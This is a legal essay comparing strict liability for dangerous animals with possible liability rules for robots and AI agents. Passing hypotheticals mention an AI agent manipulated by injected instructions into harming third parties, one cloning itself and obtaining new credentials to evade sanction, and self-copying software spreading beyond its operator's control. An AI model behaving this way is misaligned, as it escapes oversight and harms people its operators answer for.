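# Strict liability for dangerous animals as a model for AI liability

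## How the common law makes keepers pay for harm by animals

Strict liability for dangerous animals is one of the older rules of tort law, the part of the law that decides when someone must pay for harm done to another. An animal acts on its own impulses and may maul a passer-by even when the person in charge of it took every sensible precaution. Nobody can sue the animal, which owns nothing, so either the victim or a person connected with the animal must bear the loss. The common law of England and the United States, which judges build up case by case, often places the loss on the keeper, the person who owns, possesses or controls the animal. Roman law and the modern civil codes also hold keepers liable, but under different rules. Since 2010, various writers have proposed similar rules for robots and, more recently, for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little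 human direction.

Most tort claims rest on negligence, where the victim must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay even after taking all reasonable care. The difference is large in practice, because English negligence claims over animals usually fail. *Liability for Animals* (Mulheron, 2016) describes a runner who sued in negligence after a Great Dane bounded into him and sent him down a riverbank, badly breaking his ankle. He lost because the dog had never jumped up at anyone, so a reasonable owner would have had no reason to keep it on a lead.

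### Wild animals

The keeper of an animal of a dangerous species, which older cases call *ferae naturae*, is strictly liable for the harm it does. The seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale wrote that the owner must "at his peril, keep them up safe from doing hurt", and a Missouri court quoted him in 1857, according to vLex's *Strict Liability* (2016). California's model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2024), makes keepers responsible "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain their animals". A claimant has to prove that the defendant owned, kept or controlled the animal, that the claimant suffered harm, and that the animal was a substantial factor in causing it. The claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless or knew the animal was dangerous. In *Baugh v Beatty* (1949), which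 the instruction draws on, the appeal court thought it wrong to instruct the jury on what the owner knew, because the law presumes a wild animal to be vicious. In *Hillman v Garcia-Ruby* (1955), another of the instruction's authorities, the court said the basis of liability was "the keeping him at all".

Courts judge an animal's danger by its species, so a good individual record does not help the keeper. The standard English illustration is *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), which involved Bullu, described in the headnote to ICLR's *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957) as a "tame Burmese circus elephant". Several times a day, a trainer and grooms walked the circus's elephants past a funfair booth where a married couple, Johannes and Emmie Behrens, appeared before paying visitors. The couple's manager had brought in a small dog, against the circus's rules. According to CaseBriefsCo's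 *Behrens And Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd*, the dog ran out snapping, Bullu and some of the other elephants chased it, and the booth collapsed on Emmie Behrens, seriously injuring her. No elephant attacked anybody. The court rejected the circus's arguments that its elephants were not dangerous and that whoever let the dog in was to blame.

*Behrens* also shows that a keeper can be liable even when the animal is not aggressive. The judge, Devlin J, gave the example of an escaped tiger that settles amiably on somebody's bed. The keeper is liable if the sleeper wakes, sees the tiger and has a heart attack.

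American law draws this line more tightly, at least on paper. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, publishes Restatements, summaries of the common law that courts often follow. Under §507 of the second Restatement of Torts (1977), the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable only for harm caused by a dangerous propensity that is characteristic of its class or that the keeper has reason to know about. *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (Simons 2009) quotes the official example. Someone who leads a tame bear along a highway is liable if it mauls a passer-by, whatever precautions he took. If the bear escapes and falls asleep on the road, and a careful motorist runs into it in the dark, the keeper is liable only if he guarded it negligently. An American court could still reach the *Behrens* result by counting stampedes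 among the characteristic dangers of elephants, but it would be harder to fit the tiger on the bed under this rule.

The third Restatement, whose text appears in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, has a simpler rule in §22, which makes the owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for physical harm the animal causes. It defines a wild animal as one that belongs to a category that has not been generally domesticated and that is likely, unless restrained, to cause personal injury.

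Sorting species into wild and domestic has produced some odd results. English courts have classed bees and camels as domestic and zebras as wild. In *McQuaker v Goddard* (1940), a visitor to a London zoo was feeding apples to an Arabian camel when it crushed his hand in its teeth. He recovered no damages because the court classed the camel as domestic and the zoo did not know that this one was inclined to bite. The court accepted expert evidence that camels carry loads for people in many countries and live wild in none.

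One argument for a rule that ignores the individual animal is that an animal's past behaviour may be a poor guide to what it will do next. Levin and Spak (1983), in *Lions & Lionesses, Tigers & Tigresses, Bears & Other Animals*, collected cases such as the pet ocelot that had the run of a house until it attacked a three-year-old girl, who lost an eye. They remark that exotic pets which suddenly caused serious injuries had been examples of successful ownership until then. These anecdotes give no rate of attack, and the same article also lists bobcats, a wolf and a black bear that lived peaceably with families. Still, the attacks make it plausible that years of good behaviour are weak evidence that a leopard is safe.

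### Domestic animals and the "free bite"

The law presumes that dogs, horses and cattle are not dangerous. Their keepers are strictly liable only if they knew that the particular animal had a dangerous tendency and that tendency caused the injury. This is called the scienter rule, from the Latin for "knowingly". The second Restatement (§509) and the third (§23) also require the tendency to be abnormal for the animal's class. The second Restatement's commentary does not count a bull's normal dangerousness as abnormal, even though bulls are more dangerous than cows, because bulls are an ordinary part of farming.

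Courts have not quite settled how finely to divide the classes of animals. A comment to §23 invites courts to consider whether one sex of a species might be unusually dangerous. The Washington Court of Appeals' opinion in *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), a case about a ram, opens with that passage.

Jurisdictions differ on what counts as knowing that an animal is dangerous. The old English rule required actual knowledge, though second-hand knowledge could be enough. In one case, a nine-year-old girl's knowledge was enough to make her father liable. The third Restatement requires only that the keeper "has reason to know".

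Lawyers often call this the one-bite rule, but the name is only roughly accurate because a keeper can be liable for a dog's first bite. As early as 1874, Brett J in *Applebee v Percy* spoke of notice that the animal had shown "symptoms of a disposition to bite mankind", and a symptom can come well before a bite. The model jury instructions in the Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003) cite a 1936 case in which the court inferred that a woman knew her dog would probably bite because she had bought it to watch her property and chained it up in the daytime. The name can also make liability seem broader than it is, since a keeper who knows only that a horse kicks is not strictly liable when it bites.

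Some legislatures have dropped the knowledge requirement. In Illinois, a victim need only show that the defendant's animal caused the injury, that nobody provoked it, and that the victim was behaving peacefully somewhere he or she had a right to be. The statute originally covered only dogs, but a 1973 amendment added "or other animal".

New York took the opposite approach for a time. In *Bard v Jahnke* (2006), a breeding bull roaming loose in a dairy barn slammed a visiting carpenter into the pipes of a stall. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held that he could sue the owner only under the scienter rule, so a careless owner who knew of no vicious tendency was not liable. The court overruled that holding in *Flanders v Goodfellow* (2025), in which a seventy-pound dog had slipped past its owner at the front door and bitten a postal carrier in the shoulder, tearing a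 muscle. The owners said they had never seen the dog behave aggressively towards people, but two other postal workers swore that it used to snarl and hurl itself at the windows whenever they delivered.

On 17 April 2025 all seven judges held that the carrier's strict-liability claim could go to trial, because a jury might find that the owners should have known their animal was dangerous. They also held that a victim may now sue in negligence, whether or not the owner knew of the danger. The court pointed out that the old rule gave owners little reason to learn what their animals were like. It left the knowledge test for strict liability unchanged.

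### The Animals Act 1971 and the horse that bolted

England replaced its common-law rules with a statute, the Animals Act 1971. Section 2(1) makes the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species liable for any damage it causes. A species is dangerous if people do not commonly domesticate it in the British Islands and if its fully grown members are likely, unless restrained, to cause severe damage, or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. The test looks to British custom, so a camel no longer counts as domestic merely because people elsewhere load it with goods. Mulheron could find no English case decided under section 2(1). Nearly all the litigation concerns section 2(2), which covers every other species and makes the keeper strictly liable on three conditions:

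- (a) the damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if it did cause it;
- (b) that likelihood was due to characteristics "not normally found in animals of the same species", or "not normally so found except at particular times or in particular circumstances";
- (c) the keeper knew of those characteristics.

The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, considered the second half of condition (b) in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). One night in August 1996, three horses in a Devon field were terrified by an unknown cause. They pushed over an electric wire fence and a wooden one and fled for more than a mile. One of them ran into Hossein Mirvahedy's car on a dual carriageway, injuring him badly. The trial judge found the fencing adequate, so the keepers were not negligent. The Lords had to decide whether they were still strictly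 liable, given that the horses had behaved as any horse does when badly enough frightened.

The judges split three to two. Lords Nicholls, Hobhouse and Walker held the keepers strictly liable because the Act covers behaviour that is normal for a species only in particular circumstances, and horses normally bolt through fences only when severely frightened. Lord Scott, who dissented along with Lord Slynn, would have kept strict liability for animals whose abnormal characteristics the keeper knew of, and left normal behaviour to negligence. Lord Nicholls conceded that there were policy arguments on both sides. It might be fair for people who keep an animal they know to be dangerous in some circumstances to bear the risk, but the ordinary habits of common animals are part of the "normal give and take of life". He thought that choice was for Parliament to make.

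The majority's reading has greatly expanded keepers' liability. In *Welsh v Stokes* (2007), a docile horse that had never reared before reared and fell on its rider. The keepers were liable because they were experienced with horses and knew that any horse can rear. In a later case, one judge complained that the Act now makes no significant distinction between keepers of wild and domestic animals. An MP introduced a bill in 2008 to restore the earlier balance, but the law did not change (Hansard, 2008).

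Condition (c) can still defeat a claim, as it did in *McKenny v Foster* (2008). A cow separated from her calf climbed a gate, cleared a twelve-foot cattle grid and caused a fatal crash on the road. The farmer was not strictly liable because he did not know that this cow, or cows in general, could do such a thing. Mulheron notes, as Lord Scott had, the awkward result that a keeper who knows nothing about animals is safer under this condition than an expert.

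Careful keeping is no defence to either kind of claim. The keeper does have a defence if the damage was wholly the victim's own fault, if the victim voluntarily accepted the risk, or, in general, if the victim was trespassing. In *Cummings v Granger* (1977), a barmaid went into a scrapyard at night, past a "Beware of the Dog" notice and knowing about the Alsatian inside. She lost her claim because the court found she had accepted the risk. The third Restatement instead reduces damages in proportion to the victim's share of responsibility, and does not impose strict liability when the victim approached the animal for some benefit of their own.

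### Why a careful keeper should pay

The main economic argument, which Simons traces to the economist Steven Shavell's 1980 work, concerns how much of a risky activity people take on. In an invented example, keeping a leopard is worth 4,500 to its owner. Without precautions, the expected harm to the neighbours (the cost of each possible injury multiplied by its probability) is 10,000. A proper enclosure costs 2,000 and reduces the expected harm to 3,000. Spending 2,000 to avert 7,000 of harm is reasonable, so a court applying negligence would expect the owner to build the enclosure. The owner builds it, keeps the leopard and gains 2,500. The neighbours are left with 3,000 of expected harm and no compensation, so the owner and neighbours are together 500 worse off than without the leopard.

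Under strict liability, an owner who kept the leopard would build the same enclosure, since paying 2,000 for it and 3,000 in damages is cheaper than paying 10,000 in damages. But the leopard is worth less than 5,000, so the owner would give it up. If it were worth 6,000, the owner would keep it, compensate the neighbours and still be 1,000 ahead. Strict liability therefore makes owners pay for the harm their animals do, but deters them from keeping an animal only when it costs more than it is worth. This assumes that victims sue and that the owner can pay.

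In principle, a court could get the same result through negligence by asking whether it was reasonable to keep a leopard at all. Simons argues that judges and juries are badly placed to answer that question. He is unconvinced by a second economic argument, that strict liability helps victims of carelessness who cannot prove it, because courts can relax the burden of proof instead.

The third Restatement's reporters rejected as oversimplified Judge Richard Posner's economic argument that strict liability prompts owners of wild animals to consider getting rid of them. They put more weight on fairness. The few people who keep wild animals impose an unusual risk on everyone else, who impose no such risk on them. Dogs and cats are common, so the modest risks they pose are largely mutual. This reasoning explains the distinction between wild and domestic animals rather well, but it does not fit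 *Mirvahedy* well, where the animal was a horse in the English countryside. Simons adds that the economic and moral reasons offered for strict liability would justify applying it more widely than the Restatement allows.

### From escaping cattle to escaping water

Judges had extended the idea beyond animals by the 1860s. In *Rylands v Fletcher* water from a new reservoir broke through old mine workings and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner who had commissioned the reservoir was not himself careless, but Blackburn J held him liable in 1866, and the House of Lords upheld the decision in 1868. Blackburn reasoned partly from animals, comparing the flooded neighbour to a person whose grass or corn is eaten by escaped cattle. Under his rule, someone who brings onto his land a thing that he knows to be "mischievous" if it gets out must answer for the natural and anticipated consequences.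 English courts later read "natural and anticipated consequences" as a limit, and since *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994) the defendant pays only for damage of a kind that was foreseeable.

The American counterpart is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under §20 of the third Restatement of Torts, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The second Restatement also let courts treat an activity's value to the community as a reason against strict liability, but the third removed that factor.

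## Roman and civil-law rules for animals, and their use for machines

Unlike the common law, Roman law and the civil codes that draw on it seldom make liability depend on whether the keeper knew that an animal was dangerous. The owner or user is usually liable for the harm, but the law provides ways to limit or avoid that liability. Roman owners could hand over the animal instead of paying, and some German keepers can escape liability by proving that they supervised the animal carefully. More recent proposals for robots and AI would cap damages.

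### The *actio de pauperie*

The oldest of these rules is the *actio de pauperie*, a claim against the owner of a four-footed animal that did damage when no person was at fault. The owner had to give up the animal or pay for the damage. The jurist Ulpian, writing in the early third century, traced the rule to the Twelve Tables, Rome's first written code, of about 450 BC. His account opens Book 9 of the Digest, a sixth-century collection of juristic writings (English translation in Scott 1932, *The Digest or Pandects*). In one case, a groom was leading a horse into an inn's stable when the horse sniffed at a mule, which kicked out and broke the groom's leg. The jurist Alfenus advised that the mule's owner could be sued.

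The owner was liable only if the animal acted "contrary to its nature". The phrase is puzzling because Ulpian's examples include a horse that habitually kicked and an ox that habitually butted. Medieval commentators took it to mean behaviour unusual for the species. Klausberger (2025), in *Actio de Pauperie*, examines a different reading, in which a tame animal suddenly turns wild, and finds that it fits the examples. On that reading, the owner is liable for the special danger of tame animals, which is that nobody can wholly rule out such a change.

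If something outside the animal explained the harm, the claim against the owner failed. The owner was not liable when an overloaded mule shed its load on somebody, or when a horse kicked because someone had wounded it. The victim had to sue the careless driver, or whoever wounded the horse, under the ordinary law of fault. But if a horse kicked a person who was patting it, the owner was liable. An AI agent that harms a third party because an outsider fed it malicious instructions resembles the wounded horse. Under the Roman rule, the victim would have to sue the outsider, who may be impossible to find.

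The claim did not cover wild animals, because they are savage by nature. An escaped bear also no longer belonged to anyone, so its victims had no owner to sue. This is nearly the reverse of the common law, which reserves its strictest rule for wild animals.

The aediles, the magistrates responsible for streets and markets, filled part of the gap with a separate edict that forbade people to keep dogs, boars, bears or lions near a public road. According to Book IV of the *Institutes*, the textbook that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, if an owner disobeyed and a free person was hurt as a result, the owner had to pay whatever the judge thought fair. For other harm he had to pay double the damage. Liability depended on where he had kept the animal, so a claimant did not have to argue about its nature.

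### Handing over the culprit

Roman law gave the master of a slave who stole or did damage the same choice, to pay or to surrender the slave. Lawyers call this noxal surrender. Klausberger thinks it probably began as a way of letting victims take revenge on the culprit, and that jurists later saw it as a limit on the owner's loss. Gaius, a second-century jurist, defended the limit as fair because a slave's wickedness should not cost the master more than the slave was worth. A master who had ordered the wrong, or who knew of it and could have stopped it, lost this protection and owed the full amount.

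In effect, the owner lost the damages or the value of the animal, whichever was smaller. Suppose a delivery robot worth 8,000 injures a pedestrian whose damages come to 100,000. If the owner surrenders the robot under the same rule, the pedestrian recovers 8,000 and bears the other 92,000. Klausberger points out that the Roman rule left victims badly compensated when a nearly worthless animal did great harm.

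Letting owners surrender a robot instead of paying damages also weakens their reason to take care. Suppose a robot worth 8,000 has a one-in-ten chance of causing 100,000 of harm, and a safeguard costing 1,000 would remove the risk. The safeguard would avert 10,000 of expected harm but save the owner only 800, a tenth of the robot's value, so an owner who thinks only of money will not buy it.

Surrender works even less well for software. Roman surrender permanently took the animal or slave away from its owner, whereas the owner of a program can hand over one copy and keep running the rest. The copy costs almost nothing to make and may have little resale value for the victim. The remaining copies behave the same way, so surrender doesn't remove the danger. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the related problem that an AI agent under sanction could clone itself and acquire new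 credentials.

Secret models are an exception, because a rival that obtained a complete copy could ruin the developer's business. A court could also require surrender to include every copy and the rights in the underlying model. The developer of a valuable model would then almost always prefer to pay the damages, so surrender would protect only the owners of cheap systems.

Roman law also ended the victim's claim if the animal died before the parties had formally joined issue at the start of the case. This rule transfers badly to software because, applied literally, it would let an owner defeat a claim by deleting the program.

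### The Roman claim in South Africa

South African law, which inherited much of its Roman law from Holland, still has the *actio de pauperie*. In February 2017 Gerald Cloete, a gardener and refuse collector, was pulling his trolley down a street in Port Elizabeth when three dogs, mostly pit bull terrier, attacked him, and he lost his left arm.

The dogs' owner, Christiaan van Meyeren, said that he had left the gate locked and that an intruder must have broken it open. In *Van Meyeren v Cloete*, Wallis (2020), writing for a unanimous Supreme Court of Appeal, doubted that there had been an intruder but decided the case as if there had been, and still held Van Meyeren liable. The judge thought Van Meyeren's argument amounted to saying that the injuries were not his fault, which has never been a defence to this claim.

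South African owners can no longer surrender the animal instead of paying damages, so they owe the full amount even if the animal is worth nothing. Wallis notes that the right to surrender had already "fallen into desuetude" when the court confirmed the rest of the claim in 1927.

The owner still has a defence if the victim had no right to be where the animal was, or if somebody provoked it. Fear can also be a defence, because a frightened animal that reacts as any other would has not acted contrary to its nature. The keepers of the bolting horses in *Mirvahedy*, who lost in England, would probably have won on this ground in South Africa.

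A further defence comes from *Lever v Purdy* (1993). The owner of a vicious dog had gone overseas and left it with a man living in his house. A visitor coming to adjust the television asked this man to lock the dog away, but he did not, and it bit the visitor. The court held that the owner was not liable, because he had entrusted the dog to someone else, who had been negligent. Van Meyeren wanted the court in his own case to extend this defence to the negligence of a stranger who had never had charge of the dogs. Wallis refused, and doubted that *Lever* itself had struck a fair balance. The visitor had settled his claim against the house-sitter and received nothing. House-sitters and dog-walkers often cannot afford damages, whereas an owner can probably cover the risk with household insurance.

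The same difficulty would arise if a developer supplied an AI system to a small company that ran it carelessly. A *Lever* rule would release the developer and leave the victim with a claim against a company that might have no money.

### Slaves, robots and the *peculium*

Some writers have found Roman slavery law more useful for machines than the law of animals, because slaves ran businesses and made contracts. Pagallo (2011), in *Killers, fridges, and slaves*, compares robots to slaves because both are legally things yet make decisions that affect their owners. He is interested in the *peculium*, a fund that a master allowed a slave to manage, and does not suggest that people should treat robots as Romans treated slaves. The fund still belonged to the master, but it generally limited what he owed on the slave's contracts.

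In an example from *Book IV*, a slave borrows ten gold coins, uses five to pay one of the master's creditors, and spends the rest. The master owes the lender the first five in full, because he benefited from them, and owes the other five only up to the amount in the fund. If the fund holds three coins, the lender recovers eight in total.

Pagallo proposes a similar fund for robots. A robot's dealings would not ruin its owner, and people who traded with the robot would know that money backed its promises. For accidents, he suggests more tentatively that the law might limit the owner's liability to the robot's fund plus compulsory insurance, and he leaves open whether robots should follow the rules for children, pets or employees. In *Contracts*, a chapter of his 2013 book *The Laws of Robots*, he prefers a "digital *peculium*" for robot traders to strict liability, which he describes as a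 way to reduce the scale of an activity. In his economic argument, Shavell counts this effect as a merit, at least where the activity does more harm than good.

The main objection is that a limited fund protects the owner at the expense of the people the robot harms. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) raises this objection against proposals to make robots legal persons. A manufacturer could tell the victim to claim from the machine, which would be "an empty formality" if the machine owned nothing. Pagallo's fund does not require robots to be persons, but victims would still not be fully compensated if the fund were too small. Chesterman adds that legal systems can already create limited-liability structures, and that long-discarded slavery law is not the best argument for doing so.

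The history also gives the idea little support. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, explain that the *peculium* belonged to a set of six remedies for contract claims. Thefts and injuries committed by slaves fell under noxal liability instead. This separation makes sense because a merchant can ask about the fund before doing business with a slave or a robot, while a pedestrian injured by one has no such opportunity.

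Even in contract, three of the six remedies made the master liable without limit. One applied when he had appointed the slave to run a shop, and another when he had made the slave captain of a ship. A company that puts an AI agent in charge of its sales looks much more like a master who had a slave run his shop than like one who let a slave trade on his own account. Heine and Quintavalla would therefore hold the owner fully accountable for the tasks the system is meant to perform in the business.

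The *peculium* also gave outside creditors limited protection, because in the ordinary claim against the fund, the master first deducted whatever the slave owed him and they shared what was left. A modern version would need to stop owners from emptying the fund in this way and set a minimum size for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests requiring AI agents to have registered capital or insurance, which would help strangers only if the amount reflected the harm the agent could do, and not just what its owner was willing to risk.

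### Germany and France

Under the first sentence of Section 833 of the German Civil Code, an animal's keeper must pay compensation if the animal kills or injures a person or damages property. The Lifescape Project's *Rewilding in Germany* explains that the victim does not have to prove fault. The harm must come from what the law firm MTR Legal calls typical animal behaviour, meaning movements that come from the animal's own will and that the owner cannot foresee or control. That description would fit an unpredictable AI system quite well.

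The second sentence, which the legislature added in 1908, makes an exception for domestic animals that serve the keeper's occupation, business or livelihood. The keeper of such an animal avoids liability by proving that he took reasonable care in supervising it, or that the harm would have happened even if he had. So the owner of a pet dog is strictly liable, while a farmer whose cow does the same damage can avoid liability by proving that he fenced and watched her properly. This is still better for victims than ordinary negligence, because the burden of proof is on the farmer.

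Read literally, the second sentence would give a company a defence of due care for its AI system, while a hobbyist would be strictly liable under the first. That seems the wrong way round, since companies run AI systems on a far larger scale and can more easily insure them or pass the cost on in their prices. The word "domestic" could avoid this result, because it prevents a circus from using the defence for its lion, even though the circus earns its living from the animal. If a court thought an AI system was more like a lion than a cow, the company would be strictly liable, but the court would then be deciding much the same question as common-law courts do, which is whether the system belongs to a dangerous kind.

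The special treatment of working animals is disputed even as a rule for animals. In *Ungeklärte Fragen im Rahmen des § 833 BGB* (2016), von Danwitz argues that its criteria are no longer convincing and that it needs reform. A more basic obstacle to using section 833 for machines is that German courts generally refuse to extend strict liability by analogy and leave new cases to the legislature. Without a new statute, a person injured by an AI system would normally have to prove fault or rely on product liability.

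French law makes no exception for working animals. Article 1243 of the Civil Code (article 1385 until 2016) makes an animal's owner, or the person using it at the time, liable for harm it causes, whether it was in that person's custody or had strayed or escaped. The defendant can avoid liability by proving an overwhelming outside event or the victim's own fault, but not merely by proving that he took care.

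Under French law, an owner remains liable after an animal escapes, but in Rome the owner of a runaway bear was no longer liable. German law is closer to the French rule, since people who release animals into the wild remain liable until the animals are truly free-living, according to the Lifescape Project. The French rule would be much more useful than the Roman one to victims of software that copies itself to computers its operator does not control.

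A person harmed by a machine in France might not need the animal article, because since the early twentieth century French courts have developed a general rule that whoever has custody of a thing is strictly liable for the harm it causes. The courts define custody as use, direction and control. This definition fits a factory robot fairly easily. Custody is harder to assign for an AI agent that runs on a developer's servers, because the customer chooses the task while the developer controls how the system works.

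### What the European Union has done

European lawmakers considered several of these ideas. A draft European Parliament resolution of May 2016 raised the question of whether robots should count as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects. The resolution that the Parliament passed in February 2017 is better known for the suggestion that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, which Chesterman discusses.

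In 2019 an expert group convened by the European Commission advised against giving machines legal personality. It recommended strict liability for operators of technologies that could cause significant harm in places open to the public. Where a machine did the work of a human assistant, the group wanted the operator to be liable for it as an employer is liable for staff.

The Parliament went further in October 2020, when it asked the Commission to propose strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems. Operators could not have avoided liability by showing that they had taken care or that the system had acted autonomously. They would also have had to carry insurance. The proposal capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or certain serious non-material harm that led to economic loss.

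These caps did not depend on the machine's value. The pedestrian with damages of €100,000 would have recovered the full amount rather than 8%. The caps would have mattered in larger accidents, because everyone harmed by the same operation of a system had to share one maximum. If ten people had each suffered €500,000 of injury, they would each have received €200,000.

For AI systems outside the high-risk list, the Parliament would have let operators avoid liability by proving that they were not at fault. Strict liability depended on how dangerous the kind of system was, as in the common law of animals, while the rule for other systems resembled the German rule for working animals.

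The Commission did not take up the plan. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive that kept fault as the basis of liability and mainly helped claimants with evidence. For example, the directive would have let courts presume in some cases that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement.

The European Union has a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Heine and Quintavalla had noted that it was unclear how the old directive treated software. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise later from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply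 security updates. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

None of these European measures adopted a keeper rule modelled on animals. The Parliament's 2020 proposal came closest, because it would have made the people who ran a dangerous system pay without proof of fault, but it never became law. The new directive mainly covers manufacturers and still requires a defect. If an AI system injures someone despite being as safe as the public is entitled to expect, the victim must rely on national law. In France that may mean the general rule on custody of things, and in Germany it will usually mean proving fault.

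## Proposals to treat robots and AI agents like animals

Roboticists compared robots to animals well before European lawmakers did. In *Robots as Animals*, a 2009 robotics conference paper, Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu argued that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, just as the owner of a domesticated animal is.

The legal philosopher John Danaher explains the reasoning in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), a post on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. Even the best trainer cannot control a horse at every moment, but the horse's owner may still have to pay if it bolts through a farmers' market. Likewise, the people behind an autonomous robot should not escape liability just because even the best programmer cannot predict everything it will do.

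The animal model also avoids problems that arise from treating robots as legal persons or as products. A robot that counts as a legal person may have no money to pay damages. If it counts as a product, a defect is hard to prove when the robot may have worked properly as it left the factory and learned harmful behavior in its owner's house.

The 2009 rule is milder than the comparison suggests, because it rests on negligence and so gives victims little beyond what ordinary negligence law already provides. If a robot lawnmower strays through a hedge and injures a neighbour, the neighbour has to prove that the owner supervised it carelessly, for example by ignoring a broken boundary wire. Under the scienter rule, even a careful owner would have to pay if he knew that this mower, unlike others, tended to stray.

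A year later, Kelley, Schaerer and colleagues (2010), in *Liability in Robotics*, changed the framework's main distinction to one between dangerous and safe robots. They suggested that governments might ban or restrict the dangerous ones, as some do with dangerous dogs. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, for instance, bans the pit bull terrier and several other types, but a court can let someone keep a dog it judges safe, on conditions such as a muzzle in public.

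This brings robots closer to the wild-animal rule, which also depends on the kind of animal. But a ban serves a different purpose from liability. It makes most sense for a machine that could do more harm than its owner could pay for, since the threat of damages would not deter that owner enough.

### Does it matter that people design robots?

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio rejected the comparison in *Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals* (2018), though they accept that robots and animals have a good deal in common. According to the University of Bergen's summary of the paper, people can train and grow attached to both, and either can help or hurt us. Johnson and Verdicchio also agree that manufacturers and owners should not escape liability for robots.

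Johnson and Verdicchio object that the comparison misrepresents why robots behave as they do. A dog's owner trains an animal that nobody designed, whereas people built the robot's circuits and understand them completely, wrote its software, and set up and guided any later learning. They would therefore apply strict liability or negligence to robots simply because robots are manufactured products with "some degree of unpredictability".

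They also stress that animals can suffer and robots cannot. This difference may determine whether it is wrong to kick a robot, but it has little to do with who pays when a robot hurts somebody. A leopard's keeper is liable because leopards maul people, and would be just as liable if leopards felt nothing.

Danaher doubts that design makes such a difference. People have shaped domestic animals through generations of selective breeding, while robot makers rely heavily on hardware and software that others devised. He also doubts that any team fully understands its own robot, since some of the software is too opaque for humans to understand. He argues that even full knowledge would not settle who is responsible. Biologists have mapped the genome and neural circuitry of the worm *C. elegans*, but nobody thinks they are responsible for what it does.

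He is right about opacity, and language models strengthen his point, because their developers train a network on enormous amounts of text and often cannot explain a particular answer. New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. As Farrar (2026) points out in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, nobody at City Hall had written code telling it to say so. The worm is a poor example, though, because a manufacturer creates its robots and sells them to the public, and biologists did neither with *C. elegans*.

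The argument about control draws on an experiment in which the neuroscientist José Delgado implanted electrodes in a bull's brain and used a radio controller to stop it from charging at him. As far as Danaher knows, no law requires owners to control their animals this way, and he thinks the main reason is that it would be cruel. If robots have no moral status, that reason doesn't apply to them, and the law can demand far more control from a robot's owner than from a farmer. A court might well find it negligent to run a powerful robot without a remote stop. Danaher counts bringing out this connection between moral status and control as a strength of the analogy. But the connection also means that people in charge of robots deserve less leniency than people in charge of animals, which is close to what Johnson and Verdicchio wanted.

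Rules that make an animal's keeper liable would not cover a robot's manufacturer, just as they do not cover a breeder who has sold a dog. Suppose 10,000 household robots all tend to knock people over on stairs. Making the owners pay would compensate the victims, but only the manufacturer can correct all 10,000 machines, and it would lose money only if buyers started avoiding its robots. Product liability applies to the manufacturer directly, provided the victim can prove a defect.

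A legal system can have both rules. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021), a law review article on legal analogies for AI, lists *animal* and *product* side by side as two ways of treating AI as property.

### Kate Darling and the pig on trial

The best-known case for comparing robots to animals is *The New Breed* (2021), a book by Kate Darling, a robotics researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Darling thinks it is a mistake to measure robots against humans. People have worked for thousands of years with animals that sense, learn and make decisions for themselves. Oxen pulled ploughs and pigeons carried messages because they could do things that people could not do, or could not do as well. Darling expects robots to be useful in the same way, with people remaining responsible for them.

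Medieval European courts sometimes blamed the animal itself. They tried pigs for injuring children, gave them defence lawyers and sentenced some to death. When locusts destroyed crops, an official summoned them to court by shouting into the countryside. Darling told WIRED that some early proposals about robots resembled this a little too closely. Their supporters reasoned that if nobody could have foreseen the harm, the robot itself had to be accountable, perhaps as a legal entity like a corporation.

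Kate Darling's suggestions in *The New Breed* put the duties on people. Grommé, Odendaal and ten Berge (2023), in a review with the same title, list licences for owners or operators, compulsory training, disclosure of risks and robotics commissions. They trace the approach to old regulations on oxen, which gave people a lasting responsibility of care. Most of these measures are meant to prevent accidents. They could help a victim show that an untrained operator was careless, but they would not compensate someone injured by a robot whose owner had been careful.

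Darling acknowledges that robots and animals differ. She said on Science Friday that nobody can dictate an email to an animal, and told WIRED that robots, unlike animals, can pass on people's secrets and are created by corporations. "Don't blame the robots," she writes in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *The New Breed*, blaming companies' decisions instead. This is a significant concession, because a company can change how a robot behaves long after selling it, whereas a kennel can't instruct a dog it has sold. An owner who had no say in the change could fairly object to paying for the result.

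In an essay that MIT News quotes, she also wrote that robots have a different type of intelligence from ours and will not "eventually catch up" as computing power grows. That claim has dated, because AI agents now do skilled human work such as writing software and breaking into computer systems, which makes it harder to compare them to oxen. Her view of responsibility can still hold, because an animal's intelligence does not reduce its keeper's liability.

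### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

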